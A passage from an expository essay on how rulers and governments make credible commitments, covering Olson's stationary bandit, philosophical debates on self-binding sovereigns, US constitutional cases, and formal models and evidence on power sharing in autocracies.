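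A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because he will soon be gone and other bandits will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out will be stealing from the same people next year, so he does better by taking a regular share and leaving them a reason to produce. Olson calls such a ruler a stationary bandit and compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. He calls the ruler's stake in everything his subjects produce an encompassing interest.

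The encompassing interest also gives the ruler a reason to spend money on his subjects. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will keep spending on roads and order as long as each extra coin raises that income by more than three coins. Spending beyond that point would still benefit his subjects, but he would lose money on it.

An autocrat raises taxes until a further increase would bring in less revenue. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) prove that a majority that controls a democracy takes less for itself than an autocrat would, because its members also earn income in the market. Olson gives an example in which the government collects a third of all income and the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. An autocrat breaks even on that dollar, because he loses a dollar of tax on the lost income. A majority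 that earns a third of the country's income also loses a dollar in earnings, so it would have stopped raising taxes sooner. McGuire and Olson also show that a majority takes nothing for itself if it earns a large enough share of the country's income.

According to McGuire and Olson, the bandit gains by making clear that he will take only a given percentage of what people produce. He has difficulty doing this because his interests change during the year. In the harvest model, a share of one half suits him best before the planting, but after the harvest he would like to take p. Only his interest in later harvests then holds him back, so his restraint lasts only as long as he expects to be there to collect them.

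Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A secure ruler with a δ of 0.95 values the yearly tax at 200 and leaves the mill alone. If he learns that he will probably fall within the year, the tax is worth only about 10 to him, and he seizes the mill. In general, Olson says, a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it while in power, so a ruler with no reason to care about the future goes back to acting like a roving bandit.

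Restraint out of self-interest is therefore different from binding, even though a secure ruler may behave the same way under either. A bound ruler would leave the mill alone even in his last year, because he couldn't seize it or would lose more than 100 by doing so. Staking a reputation is closer to self-interest than the other commitment devices are, because it also stops working when the ruler has no future to protect.

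Even while a ruler is secure, a farmer deciding whether to plant an orchard needs to know how he will be treated in ten years, when the ruler may be ill, facing a revolt or dead. Olson argues that an autocrat's promises "are never completely credible" because an autocrat, by definition, can overrule any judge. He thinks this helps explain why subjects have so often wished their kings a long life and accepted the kings' sons as heirs. A king who cares what his son will inherit has a reason to look further ahead.

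In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996) tested the theory by comparing autocrats who had been in power for different lengths of time. They argue that a new autocrat has good reason to think only of the near future. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year and 20% in his second, but below 10% in most years after his sixth. As the theory predicts, property and contract rights were better protected under autocrats who had ruled longer. Clague and colleagues also tested whether autocrats last longer because they protect property, and concluded that this didn't account for their result.

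They found that these rights were also stronger in older democracies, but they believe the reason is different. A democracy lasts only if leaders who lose an election leave office, and this requires courts that those leaders do not control. The same courts can protect a mill from a government that wants to seize it.

### Testing the argument in a laboratory

The effect of commitment is hard to isolate in history because countries differ in many other ways. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, therefore turned a simplified version of Acemoglu's model into a game, which 160 students at a university in Argentina played in 2012. The instructions called the two roles player 1 and player 2 so that the students wouldn't think of the game as politics. After two practice rounds, the students played four rounds for money and earned an average of about $22.50 each.

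The citizen in this game chooses an effort e of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and earns 0.5 + 2e. He also enjoys leisure worth (1 − e²)/2, which the ruler cannot tax. The two players' combined payoff is 2.5 if he works as hard as possible, but only 1 if he does not work. Before choosing his effort, he offers the ruler a payment for giving up the power to tax. The ruler either accepts or keeps the power and promises a specific tax.

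Galiani and colleagues randomly assigned the students to four treatments, which differed only in whose promises were binding. The computer enforced those promises, so the experiment measures the value of a binding promise but doesn't test whether a real ruler could make one.

| Whose promise binds | Predicted total | Actual total | Ruler's payoff | Citizen's payoff | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
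| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 8 of 80 |
| The ruler's, with a 25% chance | 1.88 | 1.53 | 1.04 | 0.49 | 3 of 80 |
| The ruler's, with a 75% chance | 2.50 | 1.96 | 1.24 | 0.72 | 2 of 80 |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 41 of 80 |

Only large improvements in commitment raised the total. When the ruler's promise had a 25% chance of being binding, the total rose by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory predicted 0.88. A 75% chance raised it by 0.44, and making the citizen's promise binding raised it by 0.50.

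The weak commitment probably failed because it left so little room for error. With a 25% chance of enforcement, the theory predicts that the ruler will promise a tax of 1. At that tax, a citizen who expects the ruler to act selfishly has an expected payoff of 0.5 whether he chooses medium effort or does nothing. Rulers actually promised an average tax of 1.13, at which a selfish citizen does better by not working. Citizens were right to be suspicious, because rulers whose promises turned out not to bind demanded 1.84 on average. With a 75% chance of enforcement, rulers asked for less than the theory predicted they could get, and citizens worked nearly twice as hard.

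Galiani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bracht and Feltovich with a similar result. A player seeking an investment could first put up money that he would lose if he kept all the proceeds. A large sum persuaded the other player to invest, but a small one did not work as a commitment, as one would expect if a forfeit has to be larger than the gain from cheating.

Students cooperated more than the theory predicted when nobody could commit. A ruler gave up the power to tax eight times with no guarantee of payment. The citizens then worked almost as hard as they could and paid 0.59 on average, though they could have paid nothing. Galiani and colleagues attribute this to altruism or to gratitude for being trusted. These rulers still earned less than those who kept their power, who received 0.98 on average, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

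When the citizen's promise was binding, the ruler had to give up power for the pair to benefit. About half of the rulers did, and those pairs obtained 2.49 of the possible 2.5. In theory, rulers should have accepted any offer above 0.5, yet the offers they rejected averaged 0.74. These refusals may have been reasonable, because citizens worked harder under unbound rulers than the theory predicts, and the rulers who refused ended up with 1.02 on average. Accepted offers averaged 1.19 and left the citizens who made them with an average of 1.30, while citizens whose offers were rejected averaged 0.49.

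## Can a supreme power bind itself at all?

In the Argentine experiment, a computer enforced the binding promises. A real king who promises to take only half of the harvest has nobody above him to enforce it. He can turn his promise into a law, but if he can make any law, he can also repeal any law, so the promise seems to leave him as free as before. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over this problem for more than four centuries, as it applies to kings, parliaments and God.

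### The power to release oneself

Thomas Hobbes argues in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, cannot bind himself by law. He reasons that the sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and that someone who can be free whenever he likes is already free. Nobody can be bound to himself, "because he that can bind, can release". An ordinary borrower is bound because only his creditor can release him from the debt, but a king who makes the law on debt can release himself.

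The French jurist Jean Bodin wrote in 1576 that a king, like a pope, cannot tie his own hands. But he thought a contract could still bind a king. A law is a command, and nobody can command himself, whereas a contract is a mutual undertaking that neither side may break to the other's harm without the other's consent. According to Bodin, God and natural law hold the king to his contracts, and because the king enforces everyone else's, he has a special duty to keep his own.

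This obliges the king but gives the lender no way to collect. A bad conscience penalizes a king who breaks his word, but the lender can't see it and has to guess how strong it is. Bodin also held that if a law the king had sworn to keep was no longer just, he could drop it without asking his subjects. Royal grants were also insecure because they lapsed when the king died, and French corporations, and even the high courts, asked each new king to confirm their privileges.

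Baruch Spinoza looked instead at the people who carry out the king's orders. In *Of Monarchy (Continuation)*, a chapter of the *Political Treatise* published after his death in 1677, he proposes treating a kingdom's fundamental laws as the king's permanent orders. Ministers then obey the king by refusing any later order that conflicts with those laws, just as Ulysses' crew obeyed him by ignoring his shouts from the mast. Even Hobbes's king, who can repeal a law by saying so, needs officers to collect a tax. If they refuse, he is bound, even though nobody has authority over him.

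Ministers may give in, since the king can dismiss them. Spinoza admits that laws alone are weak, and thinks that subjects would do better to submit completely than to bargain for meaningless guarantees. He therefore wants an army of citizens, with no mercenaries, so that a king who broke the fundamental laws would anger the men he needed to enforce his will. He also wants a large council whose members come from every clan and serve for only a few years. The king may choose only among the opinions the council puts to him, and an opinion with fewer than a hundred votes is void. Nearly every man who bears arms can hope to sit on this council, which gives him a reason to defend it.

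### Two kinds of omnipotence

In *Evil and Omnipotence*, J. L. Mackie (1955) asks whether an all-powerful God could make rules that then bind him. If he could, there would be things he couldn't do once the rules were made. If he couldn't, there is already something he can't do. Mackie finds the same puzzle in law, where one can ask whether the British Parliament could forbid every future parliament to nationalise the banks, and also forbid the repeal of that ban. Either answer seems to show that Parliament is not, or will not remain, legally all-powerful.

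Mackie's solution is to separate laws about what people may do from laws about what the legislature may do. Suppose Parliament now has unlimited power to make laws about the legislature. It could use that power to stop later parliaments from making certain laws about banks. So today's Parliament can't have this power if every future parliament will be free to make any law about banks. An institution that lasts through time therefore can't have unlimited power of both kinds at every moment.

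In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction between continuing and self-embracing omnipotence. A parliament with continuing omnipotence can do anything at any time except limit its later self. A parliament with self-embracing omnipotence can also limit its later self, by permanently giving up a power. If Parliament were the ruler in the loan example, continuing omnipotence would leave it with 0, because it could always repeal its promise to repay. Self-embracing omnipotence would let it earn 8 by passing a repayment law that no later parliament could repeal.

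Logic doesn't determine which kind of omnipotence a parliament has. British courts have treated the UK Parliament's as continuing. According to a guest paper for the Institute for Government's *Review of the UK Constitution* (2023), Parliament can traditionally legislate on any subject but can't bind a future parliament on either the content of laws or the procedure for making them. Since 2016, a British statute has declared the Scottish Parliament permanent and required a referendum in Scotland before it can be abolished. On the traditional view, Westminster could lawfully repeal that statute by an ordinary vote, although doing so without Scotland's consent would break a solemn political commitment.

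The legal scholar David Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, reports some disagreement about whether Parliament can bind itself in how it legislates. If Parliament passed a statute requiring an unmistakably clear statement to override European law, British courts would enforce that requirement, but Parliament could easily meet it. Law had little doubt that the courts would accept a statute taking Britain out of the European Union, and Britain did leave in 2020.

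Some philosophers doubt that any legislature could have self-embracing omnipotence. Suber (1990) argues in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox* that permission to contradict an earlier rule doesn't remove the contradiction. This need not worry a lender, who mainly wants his money back, but Suber's other objection matters more to him. If a law is valid only because people accept it, no generation can make a clause permanent, because the next may stop accepting it. An "unrepealable" clause may survive forever, but only if each generation chooses to treat it as unrepealable. Like Spinoza's fundamental laws, it depends on people its makers do not control.

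### Constitutions that stand in the way

People usually describe a constitution as a solution to this problem, and England after the revolution of 1688 is the standard example. Law accepts that limits on the Crown made it a more trustworthy borrower, but he argues that the settlement moved the problem to Parliament, which could now break any promise and could not legally give up that power.

A written constitution can create the same difficulty by giving a government powers that it isn't allowed to surrender. The main legal example is *United States Trust v. New Jersey*. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised bondholders of the Port Authority, which the two states ran jointly, that it would not spend its reserves on commuter railways beyond certain limits without the bondholders' consent. The states made the promise so that the Port Authority could borrow more cheaply. By the mid-1970s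 both states wanted more commuter railways, so they repealed the promise retroactively. The bondholders lost in New Jersey's courts, but in 1977 the US Supreme Court struck down the repeal because the federal Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts.

The two states had bound themselves because a federal court could overrule them. But the majority and the dissenters agreed that some promises would not have held. A state can't contract away its power to protect health and safety, or its power to take private land for public use. It may even break a financial promise if this is "reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose". Anyone who lends to a state must therefore guess what a future court will consider reasonable.

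Bondholders often can't sue a sovereign state. Schelling counted the right to be sued among a company's valuable privileges, because nobody would deal with a company that was immune. A sovereign state can't make that right secure, because it can later withdraw its agreement to be sued, and Law explains that it has no way to give up that power.

American states have used this immunity against their creditors. After the Civil War, Louisiana and North Carolina amended their constitutions to forbid full repayment of their bonds, which suggests that a constitution isn't always a commitment device. Federal courts can hear suits between states, so some bondholders gave their bonds to New York and New Hampshire to collect for them, but the Supreme Court refused to let a state collect debts for private creditors. In 1904 it did allow South Dakota to sue North Carolina over bonds that South Dakota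 had received as an outright gift, and creditors began threatening to give their bonds away too.

### Being bound and seeming bound

Law distinguishes effective commitments, which restrain the person who makes them, from persuasive commitments, which make others believe that he is restrained. A dieter needs an effective commitment, because he won't lose weight if he can still raid the kitchen. A borrower needs only a persuasive one, because he can get the loan if the lender believes he is bound to repay it. Hobbes's argument rules out some effective commitments, but people may still believe a ruler who can't bind himself in law.

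Law's example is the US Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government. No court can force Congress to fund a judgment, and Congress can't bind itself to do so. Yet when the Supreme Court accepted the Court of Claims as a full federal court in 1962, it noted that Congress had refused to pay only fifteen Court of Claims judgments in seventy years, a better record than winners of private lawsuits could expect.

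Law thinks the court's new status made the government's promises even more believable. Judges command no troops, so they depend on people's habit of obeying them. If Congress ignored their judgments, it would damage that habit, and Congress needs respected courts to settle everyone else's disputes efficiently. Contractors can also infer that judges who agree to hear such cases expect Congress to pay. Law acknowledges that this reasoning is partly circular, because the courts back promises they expect Congress to keep, and their backing makes those promises more credible. He gives no evidence that contractors charged the government less, and Congress's record of paying may explain most of their trust.

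A persuasive commitment may also be a deception. If a lender falsely believes that a ruler is bound, the ruler can take the loan and keep all 20. In the eighteenth century, Robert Walpole set up a "sinking fund" to convince the British public that the government would repay the national debt. Law reports that the fund helped the country's finances even though politicians raided it for other purposes. But such a fund is risky for a ruler who intends to borrow for many years, because lenders can watch what happens to the money.

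Law calls the failure to persuade others undercommitment. A government can also suffer from overcommitment, when its promises prevent it from adapting or when it refuses to make useful promises because it fears being unable to adapt. He compares this to a country that bans divorce and imprisons adulterers, where wedding vows would be highly credible but fewer people might dare to marry.

Two American cases show courts dealing with each problem in turn. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting the charter of a private college, partly because nobody would endow a college if the legislature could take it over. Other investors could now rely on state charters too, so states with little money could offer monopolies to companies that would build roads and canals. When railways arrived, the owners of the old routes might have used their charters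 to block them or demand payment.

The court avoided this in the *Charles River Bridge* case of 1837. Massachusetts had chartered a toll bridge into Boston and later a second one 260 feet away, which was to become free once its builders had recovered their investment and a fixed return. The owners of the first bridge argued that this broke the state's promise to them. They lost because their charter did not mention a monopoly and the court decided to read unclear grants in the state's favour. Justice Story dissented, arguing that nobody would risk money on such terms. Law replies that future investors could protect themselves by insisting on explicit wording, so the state escaped an old promise without making new ones worthless. It could not have escaped a second promise to careful investors in the same way. Later courts kept reading charters narrowly, and investors had to take more and more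 care.

### Who is bound?

Elster once treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he says he changed his mind partly because of a comment by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who wrote, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that even Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, put wax in his rowers' ears.

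Suppose a party of landowners expects to lose the next election and writes a ban on confiscating land into the constitution. The party gives up nothing, because it doesn't want to confiscate land. The ban restrains the party's opponents, who never agreed to it.

It makes no difference to a lender whether the ruler accepted a limit or had it forced on him. If a parliament imposes a large enough penalty for default on an unwilling king, he still gets his loan. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, also rejects the assumption that real commitments must be self-imposed. Seip's remark is therefore compatible with the claim that limits can help the person they restrain, but it undermines the habit of citing constitutions as evidence that powerful people choose to restrain themselves.

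Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, takes up the related objection that a constitution lets the dead rule the living. He opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes's defence is that some chains make a common will possible. A large group can't decide anything until it has a procedure for deciding, and the procedure is useless if people can easily reopen it.

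Even an all-powerful assembly needs a settled rule for what counts as its decision. Suppose that 40 citizens want a road, 35 want a bridge, and 25 want a harbour but prefer the bridge to the road. The road wins if the option with the most votes wins, but the bridge wins by 60 to 40 if there is a run-off between the top two. If the citizens could choose the procedure after seeing the votes, they would have the same disagreement over which procedure to use.

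But a settled procedure doesn't protect a lender, since an assembly can use it to vote for default as easily as for repayment. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a similar objection in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). According to Kis, Waldron thinks that choosing a procedure is not really precommitment, because precommitment means preventing oneself from taking particular decisions, as Ulysses did.

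Waldron argues that constitutional limits on particular decisions don't fit the story of Ulysses either. Ulysses is one man who thinks clearly before he hears the Sirens and not afterwards, whereas a people consists of many individuals who disagree in good faith. If the founders voted one way and a majority now would vote another, there is no reason to call the founders' view the people's true will and the present view a passing madness. A compulsory delay would deal with the worry that voters sometimes panic. Ulysses' crew also had exact instructions, while judges have to use their own judgment to apply vague principles to new disputes.

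Kis replies that these arguments would also count against government by an elected assembly, which Waldron accepts. Elected representatives, too, may disagree with most citizens, and they follow their own convictions instead of taking instructions. Kis thinks that people who never lose self-control can still have a good reason to bind themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions.

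Waldron and Kis debate whether a people that accepts such limits still governs itself. A lender wants to know whether the limits will hold, and the main danger for him is disagreement. Because a later majority may sincerely believe that the debt was unjust or that the money should go to the poor, he is safe only if that majority can't act alone.

### Dividing power or giving it away

The natural remedy is to divide the supreme power so that no single part can break the promise. According to Law, Elster credits Jeremy Bentham with first stating this idea explicitly. In Elster's words, a single-chamber assembly is "unable to make itself unable to untie itself from the mast." If a second chamber has to agree, neither chamber can break the promise alone. Political scientists call each chamber's vote a veto point, a stage at which somebody can block a change of policy.

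In the loan example, the lender will lend only if the chance of default is below one in six. He won't lend if a single assembly has a 30% chance of voting to default. If two chambers must agree to default, and each independently has a 30% chance of voting for it, the chance of default falls to 9%, and he lends. But if the same party controls both chambers and they always vote together, the chance is still 30%. The number of chambers therefore matters less than whether they have different reasons to keep the promise.

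Division also makes sensible changes harder, which is Law's problem of overcommitment. If each chamber independently has a 90% chance of approving a delay in repayment during an invasion, the chance that both approve it is 81%.

Hobbes would not have been satisfied, because he argues that whoever else has the right to dissolve a parliament also has the right to control it, and is the real sovereign. This regress would be a problem if one person or body had to have the final say on everything, but authority can be divided. In the United States, a federal court can enforce a state's debts without running its schools, and a president has sent troops to enforce a court's judgment against a state. But there is nobody above the federal government to enforce a judgment against it. Chief Justice Jay observed in 1793 that when someone sues the United States, there is no power that the courts can call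 to their aid.

The parts of a divided government, acting together, are still as free as Hobbes's king. After 1688 the king could not tax without Parliament, but the two together could still repeal any law. A government can bind itself as a whole only by giving some power to people who will not simply hand it back. Mackie asked whether the Parliament that was legally sovereign over Australia in 1899 could have ended its own sovereignty there by 1933. On the strict doctrine of continuing omnipotence, it could not, and Law notes that in theory Britain can never permanently give up control of Australia. In practice, Australian judges, officials and soldiers would ignore an order from London. Britain is bound because Australians now hold the power, so it is no longer supreme there.

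Similarly, a government that wants to bind itself to repay its debts can remain supreme in war, religion and everything else, but somebody it doesn't control must be able to stop it from defaulting. If it could take that power back by force whenever it liked, its lenders would be no safer than before.

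## Why would a ruler create a body that can depose him?

The economist Roger Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that a ruler may create a body that can depose him because he needs people to fight for him to win the throne. They won't fight for someone who will be free to cheat them once he has won, and his promises to them hold only if somebody he doesn't control can stop him from breaking them.

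### Paying captains after the victory

In Myerson's model, an island yields its ruler a revenue of R a year, but rivals challenge him at random, on average λ times a year. Each side relies on captains, who could be commanders with their own troops or party workers who deliver votes. If a leader has n captains and his rival has m, he wins with probability

p = nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ).

The exponent s measures how much a side's number of captains affects its chance of winning. If s is 1.5, a side with twice as many captains as the other wins about 74% of the time.

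Fighting costs each captain c. In return he gets a yearly wage, which starts only if his leader wins and stops when his leader falls. In Myerson's main example, R is 90, c is 5, s is 1.5, and challengers arrive at a rate λ of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. Everyone discounts future income at a rate i of 5% a year.

A wage of y that lasts until the next challenge is then worth y/(i + λ), or 4y. A captain will fight if his chance of winning times 4y is at least 5, so the lowest wage he will accept is

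c(i + λ)/p.

At even odds, this is 2.5 a year. It falls as the leader recruits more captains, because each of them is then more likely to be on the winning side.

Suppose the leader and his rivals have 30 captains each. If he wins, he will owe his captains 75 of his yearly income of 90. If he pays them, he keeps 15 a year and has an even chance of surviving each challenge, so his position is worth 100 to him. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger arrives and finds him undefended. His position is then worth 90/(i + λ), or 360, so he will cheat them. The captains can work this out before the battle, so they stay at home.

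### How many captains find out?

The captains can punish a leader only by withdrawing their support, so his promises are more credible if many of them will withdraw it when he cheats one.

Myerson calls a leader absolute if each captain deals with him alone and never learns how he treats the others. If he cheats one captain, only that captain deserts him. Cheating one of his 30 captains saves him 2.5 a year and lowers his chance of winning the next battle only from 50% to about 49%. This raises the value of his position from 100 to about 115, and each further captain he cheats raises it again.

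A ruler can make his promises more credible by holding a court where his captains meet regularly and hear one another's complaints. Even if a captain is missing, the others can infer from his absence that something is wrong. In the model, one complaint is enough to make all the captains stop supporting the ruler.

Myerson calls the court weak if the captains can only refuse to help when the next rival appears. Cheating them all is still worth 360 to the leader, so a weak court restrains him only if honest rule is worth more than that. If he and his rivals had 10 captains each, he would keep 65 a year, and honest rule would be worth about 433. With 30 captains on each side, honest rule is worth only 100, so his captains won't trust him.

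A court is strong if a leader who loses its confidence faces a challenge at once. Under a strong court, a leader who cheats falls immediately and gets nothing, so he can credibly promise as much as his revenue will cover.

| Kind of leader | What happens if he cheats a captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only that captain deserts him | 12.03 |
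| With a weak court | All desert him at the next challenge | 16.13 |
| With a strong court | He falls at once | 38.1 |

When leaders with strong courts compete, each chooses the force that suits him best against the others. In the example, each has 30 captains, who together receive 83% of the revenue. An absolute leader, or one with a weak court, cannot recruit anyone against a force of 30. Myerson proves that leaders without strong courts are unable to recruit against such rivals whenever s is above about 0.76.

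Myerson's first proposition states that an absolute leader would always be better off committed to a larger force than he can credibly keep, even if his rivals are weak enough for him to recruit some captains without that commitment. If he can credibly keep n captains, he must lose nothing by keeping the last of them at the going wage. Adding slightly to the force at that wage would leave him almost no worse off, and it would improve the odds of winning, so every captain would accept lower pay. An absolute leader can't get this saving because his captains can't check how many of them there are, and they suspect him of keeping fewer to save on wages.

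### Before the battle and after it

The leader wants the court most when he is about to fight. Just before a battle against 30 captains, his prospects are worth 50 if he has 30 captains of his own and about 44 if he has 23.3. Once he has won and no rival is in sight, he would rather have 23.3, because his position would then be worth 108.6 instead of 100. He would like even better to pay nobody, if all his captains could do in response was desert him at the next challenge. The captains therefore need a court that he can't dissolve after the victory.

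The prospect of a long peace makes the problem worse. A leader without a strong court keeps paying his captains only because he will need them again. Myerson shows that such a leader can credibly promise them at most a share pλ/(i + λ) of his revenue. This share shrinks towards zero as challenges become rare. The other numbers in this table are the same as in the example.

| Average time between challenges | Most he can promise without a strong court, at even odds | Share that captains receive when all leaders have strong courts |
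|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 83% |
| 20 years | 25% | 80% |
| 100 years | 8% | 77% |

A claimant to a throne needs supporters, and he recruits them by promising rewards once he rules. The more secure he will be as ruler, the less reason they have to believe him, because he could break his promises and keep the throne. He can make his promises more credible by giving his supporters a way to remove him.

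### What makes the court's threat credible?

Hobbes would ask who makes the court do its part. Myerson answers that no superior is needed, because each captain does what he expects the others to do. Against a force of 30, a leader with fewer than about six captains has so little chance of winning that even his entire revenue would not be enough to pay them for the risk. A captain who expects the rest to desert will therefore desert too. A complaint in court signals the captains to stop expecting each other to stay and start expecting each other to desert.

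The captains might also come to expect equal shares of the revenue, which would make the leader just one member of an oligarchy. Since every newcomer would then receive a full share, the members prefer to keep the group small. In the example, competing oligarchies settle at 18 captains each. An oligarchy facing a monarch with 30 captains would choose to have 22 and would win only about 39% of the time.

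A court protects its own members first. Myerson notes that courtiers may not mind if the leader cheats people they regard as outsiders, so a foreign lender can't rely on the court to protect him. But courtiers may defend a wider set of rules if the leader publicly respected those rules while gaining supporters, because breaking them would make his supporters wonder what else he might do.

Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorised their own courtiers, which seems to contradict the theory. Myerson replies that an established tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares organise against him, and that the people who first helped such men to power must have misjudged them. This explanation may be true, but it is hard to test because it can be applied to any tyrant after the fact.

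### Giving office to a rival

Almost all modern dictators have institutions that look like limits on their power. According to Anne Meng's *Accessing the state* (2019), autocrats between 1946 and 2008 had a ruling party 87% of the time, a legislature 85% of the time and a constitution 93% of the time. Yet 44% of leadership changes in those years were not peaceful, and half of the 471 coups attempted between 1950 and 2014 succeeded. Most ruling parties did not outlast their founding leader.

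Meng concludes that an institution binds a ruler only if it shifts power to people who could replace him. A vice president or defence minister has money, followers and a public position, so other members of the elite know whom to rally around if the ruler breaks his word.

Meng's model shows when a ruler would make such an appointment. Suppose that the ruler and a rival can divide 100 this year and 100 next year, and that a fight would destroy a tenth of what is left to divide. The rival has an 85% chance of winning a fight this year. Next year his chance will be between 0 and 90%, and 45% on average. If he fights now, he can expect 0.85 × 180, or 153. If he keeps the peace, he can get at most 100 from the ruler this year and can expect only about 40 next year, when he will probably be weaker. That total of about 140 is less than 153, so he fights.

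The ruler can prevent a fight by giving the rival an office that keeps his chance next year from falling below 28%. That raises his average chance to 59%, which is worth 53 to him, so he has no reason to fight. The ruler gets nothing this year but can expect 47 next year, compared with 27 from a fight.

With these numbers, the ruler makes the appointment only if the rival's chance of winning this year is above 78%. Otherwise he can buy peace with money alone. The model therefore predicts that only rulers who are weak when they take office will bind themselves. It also predicts that a ruler will never give away more than he has to.

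Meng illustrates this with two African countries that had been mostly or wholly under French rule. Ahmadou Ahidjo was unpopular when he became Cameroon's first president in 1960, and many saw him as a French collaborator. He gave cabinet posts to leaders from other regions, and in 1975 he appointed Paul Biya as prime minister and constitutional successor, who took over peacefully in 1982. In Côte d'Ivoire, Félix Houphouët-Boigny was a hero of the independence movement with few serious rivals. He left the vice presidency vacant and ruled until 1993, eleven years longer than Ahidjo.

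In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng compares Tanzania with Guinea. Both had a single ruling party, an assembly and regular elections. Tanzania also had a designated successor and a stable vice presidency, and power changed hands peacefully four times. Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, had no defence minister or prime minister for more than half his time in office. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and abolished the party, the assembly and the constitution.

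Constraints that a weak ruler accepts may not survive under a stronger successor. In a 2021 interview with Meng, the lawyer Robert Amsterdam discussed how Biya had tried to undo many of the limits on Cameroon's presidency.

### When does a despot's constitution hold?

The appointment works in Meng's model because the ruler can't take it back. A real ruler may be able to dismiss a minister or bribe a legislature. Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, works out what kind of legislature could withstand such a ruler.

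In this model, the leader announces a tax, people decide how much to produce, and then he asks the legislature to approve a higher tax. He can bribe its members, or ignore their vote and use force against those who opposed him. The members, who don't care about the taxpayers, resist because the public will turn on a leader who breaks his word and on everyone who sided with him, and one of his opponents will then take his place.

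Suppose there are 100 members, and becoming leader next year is worth 90. If it takes 50 members to block the tax, each of them has a one in 50 chance of becoming leader, so a bribe has to be at least 90/50, or 1.8.

| Votes needed to raise the tax | Members needed to block it | Smallest bribe per member | Total cost of bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 51 | 50 | 1.80 | 91.8 |
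| 100 | 1 | 90 | 9,000 |

If the leader needs only ten votes, he can buy them cheaply. If he needs every vote, he can't afford to bribe everyone, but he can have a lone objector arrested. A constitution binds him only if the required majority lies between these extremes and the legislature is large enough to make bribery too expensive and repression too difficult.

Bandeira also finds that members should vote openly. In a secret vote, the leader can bribe a few more members than he needs. No single vote then decides the matter, so each member may as well take the money, and the public can't tell whom to punish. Unlike Schelling's voter, who was safer when his vote was secret, a legislator who is supposed to restrain a ruler is more useful when his vote is public.

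The legislature must also contain enough members who could plausibly replace the leader, since the others have nothing to gain by resisting him. Bandeira suggests that this helps explain why constitutions that work in one country often fail in another. Eswatini became independent in 1968 with a British-style parliament, and five years later King Sobhuza II abandoned the constitution and ruled by decree. In Sudan, the army agreed in 2019 to share power with civilians under a constitutional charter, then took back full control in a coup in 2021. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because poor countries with few strong politicians differ from rich ones in many other ways.

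### Do rulers who share power last longer?

Sharing power can also get a ruler overthrown. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, distinguish it from handing out money. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid public jobs, but the jobs don't help them punish the government if it stops paying. A deal shares power only if it helps the other side punish the ruler for breaking it. Where institutions are weak, the only people who can do that are those with weapons, and they can use the same weapons to overthrow him even if he has kept his word. Meng and colleagues therefore consider the overall effect on a ruler's survival ambiguous.

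The political scientist Jack Paine argues that the danger is greatest when the appointment turns a weak rival into a moderately strong one. In his account, a ruler whose rival is inherently very weak or very strong will survive without sharing power, so he has a reason to share it only with rivals in between. Even then he may refuse because sharing power would reduce his income, although refusing leads to an avoidable conflict.

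The best evidence that sharing power helps rulers comes from Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship*, a study of 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from independence to 2010. Regimes with rules of succession and powerful people in senior posts lasted longer, faced fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to hand over power peacefully, according to a review by Wescott (2021). Term limits mattered much less, apparently because they don't provide an heir whom others can support.

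A ruler may still lose personally by accepting limits that help his regime. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies found that 18 African leaders in countries that upheld term limits had been in office for an average of 5 years, while the median for 14 leaders who had evaded them was 16. The difference is partly true by definition, but it shows why leaders try to escape term limits.

Two other studies look at rulers who, like Myerson's leader, depended on captains. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that regimes founded by rebels are unusually durable because their leaders had to give real authority to commanders during a long war. After the victory, each side had good reason to trust the other. Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compare medieval Christian kings with Muslim sultans. In the eighth century both reigned for similar lengths of time, but the kings later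 reigned longer. The kings raised their armies through local nobles, who could bargain with them, whereas the sultans relied on imported slave soldiers. Blaydes and Chaney think this left local notables with less power to restrain a sultan.

In all of this evidence, causation could run the other way. A ruler who feels safe may be more willing to appoint a strong deputy, and a regime that has already lasted for decades has had more time to develop rules. Meng's African cases are less open to the second objection, because governments usually adopted succession rules in a leader's first year. Similarly, Canes-Wrone, Ponce de Leon and Thieme point out in *Institutional constraints on the executive, investment, and elections* that economic activity can change political institutions, so one can't simply compare investment under bound and unbound governments.

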